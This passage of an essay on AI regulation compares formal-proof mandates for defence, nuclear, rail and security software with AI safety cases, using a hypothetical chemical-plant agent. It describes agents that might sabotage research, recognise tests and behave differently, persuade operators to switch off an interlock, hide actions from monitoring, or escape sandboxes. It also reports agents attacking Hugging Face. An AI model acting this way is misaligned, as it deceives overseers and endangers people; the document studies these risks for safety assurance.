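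Leveson's complaint about missing evidence also applies to the alternatives. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) asked whether there was an empirical basis for preferring goal-based or prescriptive rules, and reached no definitive conclusion. Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work. Civil aviation has an excellent safety record and its developers mostly follow DO-178, but the software may be safe because the developers are careful rather than because they follow the standard. Serious failures are also so rare that many systems will never run long enough to show whether a standard made a difference.

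### Which problems moved

The 2004 change solved the problem of bought-in software, at least in principle. The old mandate required a specification and proof that nobody could produce for such software. Under the new rules, a supplier could instead combine an operating system's service record with tests and a separate backup. The change also made suppliers deal with sensors, crews and weather, which a proof about code leaves out, and it stopped them from treating their responsibility as over once they had completed a required method.

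Under the 2007 text, the Ministry and its contractors had to settle how much evidence was enough in each contract. A company bidding for work had to explain how it would comply, then agree with the Ministry on a strategy for providing diverse evidence. A bidder who planned an expensive proof could lose to one who promised a cheaper argument, unless the Ministry could tell before signing that the cheaper one would not be good enough. The old mandate had protected careful bidders from this competition by requiring everyone to produce a proof.

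The risk of an unlisted hazard also remained. Under Def Stan 00-55 it was a gap in the specification, and under Def Stan 00-56 it became a gap in the argument that the requirements are valid. Under either standard, someone has to think of a hazard such as turbulence over the flight deck. The new standard gave the supplier a clearer duty to look for such hazards, but the Nimrod's history shows that people with that duty can still miss the most important one.

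The move to a required argument also changed who has to judge the evidence. Any competent person with the right tools can rerun a machine-checked proof, but no program can tell whether a safety argument is sound, so a goal-based rule depends heavily on officials who can recognise a weak argument and have the authority to reject it. This matters when choosing whether to require proofs or arguments for AI. In 2004 the change freed suppliers from proofs that took months of skilled work. AI has since made many proofs far easier to write, but it has done much less to reduce the need for independent people who can judge an argument.

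The Ministry's present rule lies between the two forms. It states the goals, expects suppliers to follow recognised open standards, and lets them use something else if they can justify it. Suppliers therefore have a default to work from, and officials can compare unusual proposals with it. This arrangement depends on recognised standards already existing. Military software had them by 2014 because civil industries had spent decades developing them.

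## How far one defence standard is a guide

An opponent of provable AI safety could turn the history of Def Stan 00-55 into a short argument:

1. The Ministry of Defence dropped its requirement for proof.
2. It did so because the methods were not ready, too few people had the skills, and proofs left out too much of what mattered.
3. Advanced AI has the same problems.
4. A law requiring proof of AI safety would therefore fail too.

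The Ministry applied the requirement for six years, renewed it in 1997, and kept it for another seven years before dropping it. Officials may have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but the renewal suggests that they did not regard the early projects as a failure.

The evidence is thinnest on why the Ministry changed its mind. The reasons on record concern flexibility and bought-in components, not unready methods or scarce skills. The limited coverage of proofs explains why the Ministry would want a safety argument about the whole system, but not why it would stop requiring proof, since the 1997 issue had required both proof and a safety argument.

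These problems are far worse for AI than they were for SHOLIS if the supplier has to prove how a frontier model behaves. They are milder if the proof covers the software that confines the model instead, except for the shortage of people who can judge a specification.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a proof requirement with these problems fails wherever anyone tries it. "Fail" could mean that suppliers cannot comply, that the products are no safer, or that the authority gives up the rule. The defence record shows that the authority gave up its rule and that one supplier complied, but it contains almost no evidence about whether the products were safer. A single mandate cannot show which of its features led to its end, so it helps to compare it with other requirements for formal proof.

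### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The American company Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of software for the system without a formal specification. Jones and Thomas report that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator, decided that the software needed formal verification. A team in Britain translated two specification documents into mathematics by hand and wrote a program to convert the code into a form that MALPAS, one of the tool sets from the Malvern research, could analyse. The work ran from January 1989 to 1993. The team grew to more than 80 people, and the project cost £7 million, or about £70 per line.

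The analysts had to work out the preconditions and postconditions of individual components from the code itself, which is risky. Suppose the programmer of the wind alarm had typed `≥` instead of `>`. An analyst who derived the postcondition from the code would write this:

`alarm ⇔ wind ≥ limit`

The proof would then succeed. Someone would find the mistake only by comparing that line with an independent statement of what the alarm should do, so the team also needed the translated documents.

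Nuclear Electric, the operator, concluded in 1995 that the cost was high largely because of the manual translation, and that developers should plan for such reviews during design. The regulator did get a partial verification. Sizewell B is therefore stronger evidence against demanding proof late than against demanding it at all. A law requiring proof for AI models already in use would be even harder to meet, because a trained network has no detailed design document to translate.

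### Paris Metro line 14

Late proof can be worth having, even if it is expensive. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, also started late on its first attempt, as the SACEM signalling system already had more than 60,000 lines of code when its safety began to cause concern. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) says that engineers modelled the existing code in Z and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which they corrected before the system entered service in 1989.

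RATP then helped turn a newer method, called B, into an industrial tool. Its suppliers used B from the start on line 14, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. An engineer using B writes an abstract description of what the software must do and adds detail in steps, until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. At each step the engineer has to prove that the more detailed version still does what the previous one required. The specification exists before the code, so nobody has to reconstruct it.

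According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), the engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada (Bonvoisin gives 150,000). Nobody detected a bug in testing or in service after the proofs, and the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. This account comes from the B tool's website, so it is not independent, and undetected bugs may remain. Nine years without a correction is still an impressive record for software that drives trains.

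*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system safety mailing list, reports part of the effort spent on a project that used the B method. The project had 27,800 proof obligations, which are B's equivalent of verification conditions. People had to help the tool with 8.1% of them, or about 2,250, and this took 7.1 person-months. The tools on SHOLIS left roughly as many for people, but out of a third as many in total. The 7.1 person-months exclude the time spent writing the models, and the proofs covered only the functions relevant to safety.

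When RATP began to replace its interlockings, which keep trains off conflicting routes, it tried B but found the notation too unfamiliar to signalling engineers. No supplier used B for interlockings either. RATP turned instead to model checking, in which a tool searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a rule.

French regulations have required an independent safety assessor for such systems since 2002, but RATP chose to keep making its own assessments too. Since 2010 it has used its own proof tools on suppliers' software, whatever methods the suppliers used to check it. A supplier can therefore satisfy RATP without employing anyone who can write a proof. Bonvoisin, who managed this work, still lists "rare skills" among the drawbacks of formal methods and describes a complete formal demonstration of safety as RATP's "Holy Grail". RATP had the same problems as the Ministry,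 on a smaller range of systems, but kept using proof for more than 25 years.

### The Orange Book's top class

The US Department of Defense made proof a condition of its highest security grade. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1983, known as the Orange Book, sorted operating systems into classes from D, the lowest, up to A1. According to Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler's *Cost Effective Use of Formal Methods in Verification and Validation*, A1 required the same security features as B3, the class below. Both classes needed a formal statement of the security requirements, for example that no program may copy secret data into an unclassified file. A supplier seeking B3 could describe its system informally and argue informally that it met the requirements, while one seeking A1 had to describe its system formally and prove that the description met them.

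Even A1 did not require proof about the code. Lipner says in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that earlier drafts of the standard had a higher class, A2, which required proof down to the source code. The final version mentioned A2 only as a speculative possibility.

Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Four were at A1, and 60 were at C2 or B1, two of the lower classes. An evaluation often took two years or more. One developer quoted by Kuhn and colleagues said the proofs for A1 were not worth the cost, because most users would accept a B3 system even where official guidance called for A1. Lipner also blames low demand, though he was partly explaining his own decision to cancel an A1 project at Digital Equipment for that reason.

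Another difficulty was that suppliers had to use proof tools that the government's National Computer Security Center had endorsed. In *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems*, written for the centre, Mayer and Lu (1989) admit that these tools were not yet of production quality and that the endorsed version might not be the best one. A supplier could work with a newer version but had to submit proofs that an endorsed version could check, which might mean substantial rewriting. A law that named an approved proof checker for AI would need a quick way to approve improvements to it.

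An international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book in 1999. By 2014 the American body that applied it had decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It switched to narrow tests of particular security features.

A lighter requirement got companies to pay for formal work themselves, but it did not make such work common. The top level of FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic devices, requires a formal model but accepts an informal proof about it. These devices are also much smaller than operating systems. IBM qualified first, in 1998, with a coprocessor whose internal software it had modelled and verified by machine, although the standard did not require machine verification. Kuhn and colleagues, two of whom worked for the institute that wrote the standard, count eight evaluations at this level.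 They say that companies sought the rating for its marketing value, whereas government contracts had paid for nearly all the A1 systems. But the eight were only about 4% of the products evaluated, no larger a share than A1's.

### What varied between the cases

The civil standard IEC 61508 only recommends formal methods, even for software at its highest safety integrity level. A system at that level that works continuously may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours (over 11,000 years), which no supplier could demonstrate by testing. Jones and Thomas say that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory in the standard. They don't name the companies or give their reasons, so the resistance could reflect cost, a lack of skills or real doubts about the benefit. The railway standard EN 50128 also only recommends formal methods, though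 "highly", for its top two levels, and the Paris proofs were done because the customer insisted on them.

| Case | When proof began | Software | Who wanted proof | Who had the skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOLIS | With the specification | About 27,000 lines of code on one processor | The Ministry, as buyer | The supplier |
| Sizewell B | After coding | About 100,000 lines for one reactor | The regulator | A separate team in Britain |
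| Line 14 | With the specification | At least 86,000 lines, at version 1.0 for nine years | RATP, as buyer | The suppliers and the buyer |
| A1 systems | During development | Operating systems, while the market moved on | The US government, as buyer | A small group of specialists |
| FIPS 140, top level | During development or review | Small cryptographic devices | Suppliers, for marketing | The suppliers |

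The five cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. However, RATP in Paris and the two defence departments all faced scarce skills and proofs that covered only part of the system. RATP changed its method when B did not fit, built up its own expertise and kept asking for proof, whereas American users settled for B3 and the Ministry withdrew its rule. Whether a proof requirement survived seems to have depended at least as much on the customer as on the mathematics, which is a serious problem for the argument from history.

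The cases are less encouraging for anyone who wants proofs about frontier models. Engineers know what an automatic train driver must prevent, because trains have collided for well over a century. Line 14 also did the same job for years, so its proofs stayed relevant. The A1 operating systems, which did worst, were the most general-purpose products in the table and changed the fastest.

### How AI regulation would differ from defence procurement

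The Ministry both wrote the rule and bought the equipment. It paid for the proofs through the contract price, and if a supplier could not comply, it might have had to go without the equipment. It could also apply only part of the standard, as the Hebrides project shows. An AI regulator would not be paying for the proofs or waiting for the product, so it could more easily insist on full compliance. But it could not use a contract to pay suppliers to learn, and companies that disliked the rule could lobby the legislature to weaken it.

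Unlike a general AI assistant, defence software usually had a fixed function. This difference is a strong argument against requiring proof about the assistant's behaviour, but a much weaker one against requiring proof about the software that confines the assistant, because that software can have a fixed function.

Hazards were also easier to list for these earlier systems than they are for advanced AI. Naval engineers could learn from earlier helicopter accidents, and engineers in Paris from a long history of railway accidents. Developers of advanced AI have to imagine some accidents that have never happened. A proof requirement would therefore be most useful against familiar dangers, such as theft of a model's parameters, and least useful against new ones.

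AI developers are few and wealthy, which favours a mandate. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of the first A1 system, so few customers shared its cost. A handful of AI companies could pay jointly for one verified component and use it for millions of customers. But a regulator would find it harder to refuse a certificate to one of a few large companies than to one of many small ones. Large firms can also keep such a rule from being adopted at all, as the resistance to a stricter IEC 61508 shows.

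AI products change much faster. Many models would be replaced before a two-year evaluation finished, and a proof about one network does not cover its replacement. The problem is smaller for conventional software, because a tool can rerun old proofs after a change. Bonvoisin describes this as "push button" in RATP's case. It works as long as the specification stays the same and the change does not break an argument the proof relied on.

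Advanced AI may be able to cause far more harm than a faulty wind alarm could. That makes it easier to justify spending more on proof, but it also makes a misleading certificate more dangerous. A navy that loses a helicopter can investigate and correct its specification before the next flight, whereas there might be no chance to do so after a global catastrophe.

### Higher stakes and cheaper proof

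Proponents can accept most of this history and reply that the balance of costs and benefits has changed. In its simplest form, a proof is worth requiring when

`Δp × H > C`

Here Δp is how much the proof reduces the probability of a disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do, and C is the cost of the requirement. Suppose a proof costs £7 million, as at Sizewell B, and reduces the probability of disaster by one in 10,000. It is worth requiring if the disaster would do more than £70 billion of damage. Few accidents with military software could be that bad, but a catastrophe caused by advanced AI might be much worse. If AI also made the proof a hundred times cheaper, the threshold would fall to £700 million. A requirement that was too expensive for a defence ministry could then be worth imposing on advanced AI.

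The reply is good where a proof is possible and covers a serious danger. It shows that the Ministry's decision to stop paying for proofs does not settle whether anyone should pay for them now. But it assumes a value for Δp, which neither higher stakes nor cheaper proof provides. If a company proves a property that has little to do with the danger, Δp is close to zero, and the proof is a waste of money however large H is.

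Besides the cost of writing the proof, C also includes the benefits society loses if nobody can prove that a useful system is safe. Someone who fears human extinction may think that loss is acceptable, but they would then be arguing for a ban on such systems until the methods exist, and ought to defend it as a ban. High stakes are also a reason to spend more on inspections, hostile testing and physical security, so proof has to reduce the risk by more than a regulator could by spending the same money on those measures.

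Greater danger also does not guarantee that the authorities will keep a strict rule, and the reply gives no reason to expect that they would. The Orange Book's top classes were meant for computers holding military secrets, and users still accepted B3 systems where the guidance called for A1. If a government required proof from AI companies and the most capable model lacked one, officials would be tempted to accept it anyway, with much more money and possibly national security at stake.

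## Safety cases for advanced AI and the place of proof in them

Officials may be tempted to accept a model that has no proof, so it matters what they would ask for instead. AI companies have begun to offer safety cases, the kind of structured argument that the Ministry of Defence turned to in 2004. A safety case can include a formal proof, but those AI companies have described so far rest mainly on tests, monitoring and records of how they trained the model.

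### From a top claim to evidence

A hypothetical AI agent runs a chemical plant, using a frontier model to read the sensors, work the valves, schedule maintenance and discuss problems with the staff. The plant's reaction gives off heat, and above 180 °C it runs out of control and releases toxic gas. A small separate program, the interlock, shuts off the flow of raw material when the temperature reading reaches 140 °C, and the agent cannot override it.

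*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out an early method for arguing that an advanced AI system is safe. The developer defines the whole system, including the equipment and people around the AI, and says which outcomes would be unacceptable. It justifies its assumptions about how people will use the system, then divides the system into parts and argues that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. Finally, it looks for ways the parts could cause one together. The developer summarises the argument in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram, and can also give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities.

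Suppose the top claim is that the probability of a toxic release is at most 10 in 100,000 per year. The developer finds three ways a release could happen.

| Path to a release | What the developer claims | Evidence | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lets the reactor overheat and the interlock fails | The agent does this at most once in five years, and the interlock fails at most once in 10,000 times | Trials of the agent in a simulator, and tests or a proof of the interlock | 2 in 100,000 |
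| The agent persuades an operator to switch the interlock off | Staff almost never agree | Exercises with staff, and a rule that two people must approve | 5 in 100,000 |
| The agent or an intruder alters the interlock's program | The network keeps both out | Attacks by a hired team, or a proof about the software | 1 in 100,000 |

The total is 8 in 100,000, so the top claim holds. Then someone notices that the purchasing software sometimes switches to a more reactive raw material, and that the agent might have a cooling pump out of service on the same day. If this combination adds 3 in 100,000, the total rises to 11 in 100,000 and the top claim fails, even though the claims about the separate parts still hold. These figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to justify some of them, especially the one about persuasion.

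*Safety Cases* describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the AI is incapable of the harm, that controls would prevent the harm, that the AI can be trusted even though it is capable of the harm, and, for systems far more powerful than today's, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The plant's developer cannot argue incapability, because any system that can run the reactor can also overheat it.

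The natural safety argument for earlier models was that they were incapable of causing serious harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The developer works out how an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attacks, and reports the results. A model that fails an easier version of a task should also fail the real one. The argument holds only if the testers drew out the model's best performance.

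An argument for trusting a capable system needs more steps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an agent that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage the research by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The sketch makes four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that an agent good at debating is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The last claim is plausible for research because colleagues can repeat an experiment. In the plant, a single error could release the gas, so the developer could make the same claim only if the interlock caught the errors.

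### What the evidence consists of now

Before it took its current name in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that models at the time lacked the abilities to pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. That argument weakens as models become more capable.

Anthropic has tried to write a safety case for a real model, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report examines nine representative paths to catastrophic harm. Bowman, who works for Anthropic, said that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. He also found that the usual division of arguments into capability, alignment and control did not suit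 today's models, and that working on a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for release within a month of GPT-6 Astra, so an analysis that took six months, as Anthropic's pilot did, would have described a model that customers had already stopped using. Later reports should be quicker to write because much of the argument can carry over, but somebody has to check that it still applies.

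By late 2026 OpenAI was relying on several layers of protection. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company depends mostly on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments with no live internet access) during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. Teams of its strongest models test the sandboxes by trying to break out. Evidence about alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, matters more once the model has wider access. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

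This is useful evidence, but AISI has acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. It lists basic open questions, including how to word the top claim, how to measure confidence in an argument and how far a test result applies outside the test. The plant's developer at least knows that it must prevent a release of gas, whereas the developer of a general assistant would first have to decide which of the assistant's many possible uses the top claim covers.

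### What is voluntary and what is law

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. OpenAI aspired to make this documentation a safety case, but doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

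OpenAI's guidelines contain serious internal checks. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must look for holes in the argument, estimate the risk separately and write a dissent. The training team must answer it. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist can then each veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

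The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. A safety case written under them would therefore not show that the agent was safe to put in charge of a reactor. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases as an internal process and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. No outside authority requires it to follow these particular procedures.

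Anthropic's Risk Reports also began as a company commitment. Anthropic has said, for example, that the reports will describe how it checks a sample of its training data and rewards against the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. Such a report can contain much of what a safety case needs, but the company decides what it promises to include.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must explain in a report on each model why its risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. These requirements come close to mandating a safety case, but neither the act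 nor the code requires a formal proof.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It does not require proof either, but a company that wrote safety cases into its framework would make a voluntary practice enforceable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet both this law and the European one. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, those it uses internally. An Illinois law concerns independent audits, which could test a developer's evidence whether or not it includes a proof.

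OpenAI has asked for stricter rules than these. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies should show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how to enforce this and what role governments would play.

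### Whether an outsider could rely on them

The Nimrod inquiry and Leveson warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* records the same worry about AI. An AI regulator also has less to compare a safety argument with than an aviation authority does. The developer holds the model, the training data and often the only computers set up to run the tests, and may also choose the tests. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that simple choices in the design of an experiment can greatly change what it shows about an AI system's values, and that developers may game an evaluation if they know its contents.

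OpenAI's dissent report is a good answer to part of this objection, because it gives someone the job of arguing that the run is unsafe. But that person works for OpenAI, as does everyone with a veto, and outside reviewers can find problems that staff miss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A safety case that cited the monitoring system before this review would have relied on a flawed control.

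In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people there for four months to assess claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect what they can judge. This is better than self-assessment, but OpenAI itself granted these terms, and a law would be needed to guarantee them.

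It is also unclear how much evidence should be enough. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* said that no leading developer had clearly committed to a high standard. OpenAI has since made progress by committing to write safety cases, but that commitment does not specify when a safety case should stop a release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worried about relying on a list of known risks.

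Supporters reply that a fixed standard would be premature. *Safety Cases Explained* argues that safety cases place the burden on the company that knows the model best, let it choose its own strategy and reward it for finding better safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) comes from the British tradition of safety assurance and argues that developers should learn more from its methods. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027. These are good reasons to develop safety cases now, but they are less helpful to an official who has to decide about a particular model next month and whose decision will in effect set the standard.

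The most troubling objection is that an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may recognise a test and behave better than it will in use. Even if it does not, a trial can miss a rare failure, as it could with the autonomous car. Clymer has pointed out that such a failure may still be common enough to occur in use. If a model causes one disaster in every 100,000 tasks and customers give it ten million tasks, it will cause about 100 disasters.

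In the plant, the developer claimed that the agent would overheat the reactor at most once in five years. About 15 simulated years without an incident would support this with 95% confidence, and a computer could run them quickly. But if the agent can tell the simulator from the real plant, it might overheat the real reactor ten times a year, and more simulations would not reveal this. With an interlock that fails once in 10,000 times, the risk from this path alone would be 100 in 100,000 per year, ten times the limit for the whole plant.

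Developers have partial answers. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models notice that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. A company can also monitor a model after deployment and correct the safety case when the model's behaviour changes, provided that the first failure is not a catastrophe. The most robust answer is to assume that the agent is trying to cause a release and check whether the controls would still prevent one.

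Here a proof can add something that tests of the agent cannot. A proof that the interlock's program commands the valve to close at every reading of 140 °C or more holds whether the agent is careful or hostile. The valve can still stick, and a hostile agent might wait until it does. The developer could then no longer multiply the two probabilities in the table as if they were independent.

### Four rules for one chemical plant

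A regulator could give proof a larger or smaller role in approving the agent. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | What the developer submits | What the regulator checks | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof required for the whole system | A specification, a mathematical model of the plant, its network and its staff, and a proof that the risk stays below the limit | Whether the model leaves out anything that could lead to a release | Nobody can comply, or developers define "the system" so narrowly that proof becomes easy |
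| Proof required for named components | Machine-checked proofs for the interlock and the software that confines the agent | The proofs, the specifications, the assumptions and the version installed | The law names the wrong components, or developers neglect everything else |
| Safety case in which omitting proof must be justified | An argument about the whole plant, with either a proof or a reason for its absence for each critical component | The whole argument and each reason | Officials come to accept the same excuse from everyone |
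| Safety case with free choice of evidence | An argument about the whole plant, supported by whatever evidence the developer prefers | The whole argument | A persuasive document rests on trials that the agent could recognise |

A rule that demanded proof for the whole system would require the developer to model what an operator might do after talking with the agent, which nobody can do with useful precision. The developer could allow for any human response in the model, but those responses would include switching off the interlock, and the proof would fail. To get a proof, the developer would have to remove the operators' ability to switch off the interlock or replace the agent with a simple controller that cannot talk. Either change might make the plant safer, so the rule could have some benefit. But it would effectively ban the agent as designed, and it would give the developer a reason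 to define "the system" as only the reactor and the interlock.

Requiring proof for named components is much more practical. The interlock's program is small, and its specification fits on one line. A regulator's staff could run a proof checker, read that line and confirm that the plant has installed the version that the proof covers. They would still need a chemical engineer to judge whether 140 °C is the right temperature.

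The benefit would be limited. If half of the interlock's failures come from errors in its program and the rest from valves and sensors, proving the program correct would lower the risk on that path from 2 to 1 in 100,000. If another proof removed the risk that someone could alter the program, the total for the original three paths would fall from 8 to 6 in 100,000. The most likely path, persuading an operator, would remain at 5. A developer that had to submit only the proofs would have no legal reason to reduce that last risk, much as a supplier under the proof mandate could ignore a faulty sensor outside the software.

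A safety case with free choice of evidence would also require the developer to address persuasion and purchasing. But the developer could support its claims about the interlock with simulator trials alone, even though a proof would be affordable and would hold however the agent behaved. The regulator's staff might not ask for a proof if they did not know one was possible. A developer that paid for one could lose the contract to a cheaper rival, as careful bidders could under Def Stan 00-56.

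If the developer must justify omitting proof, it has to discuss the whole plant and explain any missing proof. This is easy for the frontier model inside the agent, since no existing tool could prove that the model will never try to overheat the reactor, but the developer would have to say what protects the plant instead. Omitting proof for the interlock would be hard to justify. As tools improve, officials might stop accepting a reason they accepted in 2026, even if the law stays the same. Under the Ministry of Defence's present rule, contractors similarly either follow recognised practice or justify an alternative.

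"Not reasonably practicable" could become boilerplate. Publishing the reasons would help, because a rival that had proved the same kind of component could show that the excuse was false. The regulator could also keep a short list of components, such as interlocks, for which it would always require proof. For this plant, that combination looks better than any of the four rules alone, though it would be the hardest for the regulator to apply, because it needs both people who can judge proofs and people who can judge arguments.

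Both kinds of safety case would need the AI company, which knows how the model behaves, and the plant's engineers, who know the chemistry. A regulator would have to specify which of them is responsible for claims that depend on both kinds of knowledge, such as whether the agent can predict what happens when the raw material changes.

### Where a guaranteed safe AI certificate would fit

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. The certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues propose also bound the probability of harm, and could support one branch of a safety case.

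For the plant, the safety specification would be that the reactor never exceeds 180 °C. The world model would include three limits: the sensor reads at most 3 °C too low, the reactor warms by at most 5 °C while the valve closes, and the raw material already inside can heat it by at most 25 °C more, even with no cooling. The highest possible temperature is then:

`140 + 3 + 5 + 25 = 173 °C`

This seems to prove the claim, but the verifier has to consider everything the agent might do. The agent could keep the reactor at 60 °C, where the reaction is slow, and continue to add raw material. The material would build up unreacted, and once the agent warmed the reactor, it could release far more heat than the 25 °C allows for. An agent that behaved well in the simulator would never show this. The engineers would find it when they tried to justify the 25 °C limit for every sequence of commands, and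 could add a second condition to the interlock's specification:

`feed open ⇒ 90 < reading < 140`

With the feed shut at low temperatures as well, much less raw material can accumulate, and chemists can work out whether 25 °C is now a safe limit.

In the safety case, the certificate would support the claim that the reactor stays below 180 °C as long as the assumptions hold. Each assumption would become a further claim with its own evidence. Calibration records would support the 3 °C figure, valve tests the 5 °C figure and laboratory measurements the 25 °C figure. The bound would include the probability that the valve sticks, supported by maintenance records.

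Setting out the argument this way also shows when the certificate no longer applies. If the purchasing software orders the more reactive raw material, and that material can heat the reactor by 40 °C instead of 25 °C, the highest possible temperature becomes 188 °C. The certificate's conclusion about the reactor would then be invalid, even though the interlock's program would still provably meet its specification. The safety case would therefore need a claim that nobody can change the raw material without a new calculation, and someone at the plant would have to enforce that restriction.
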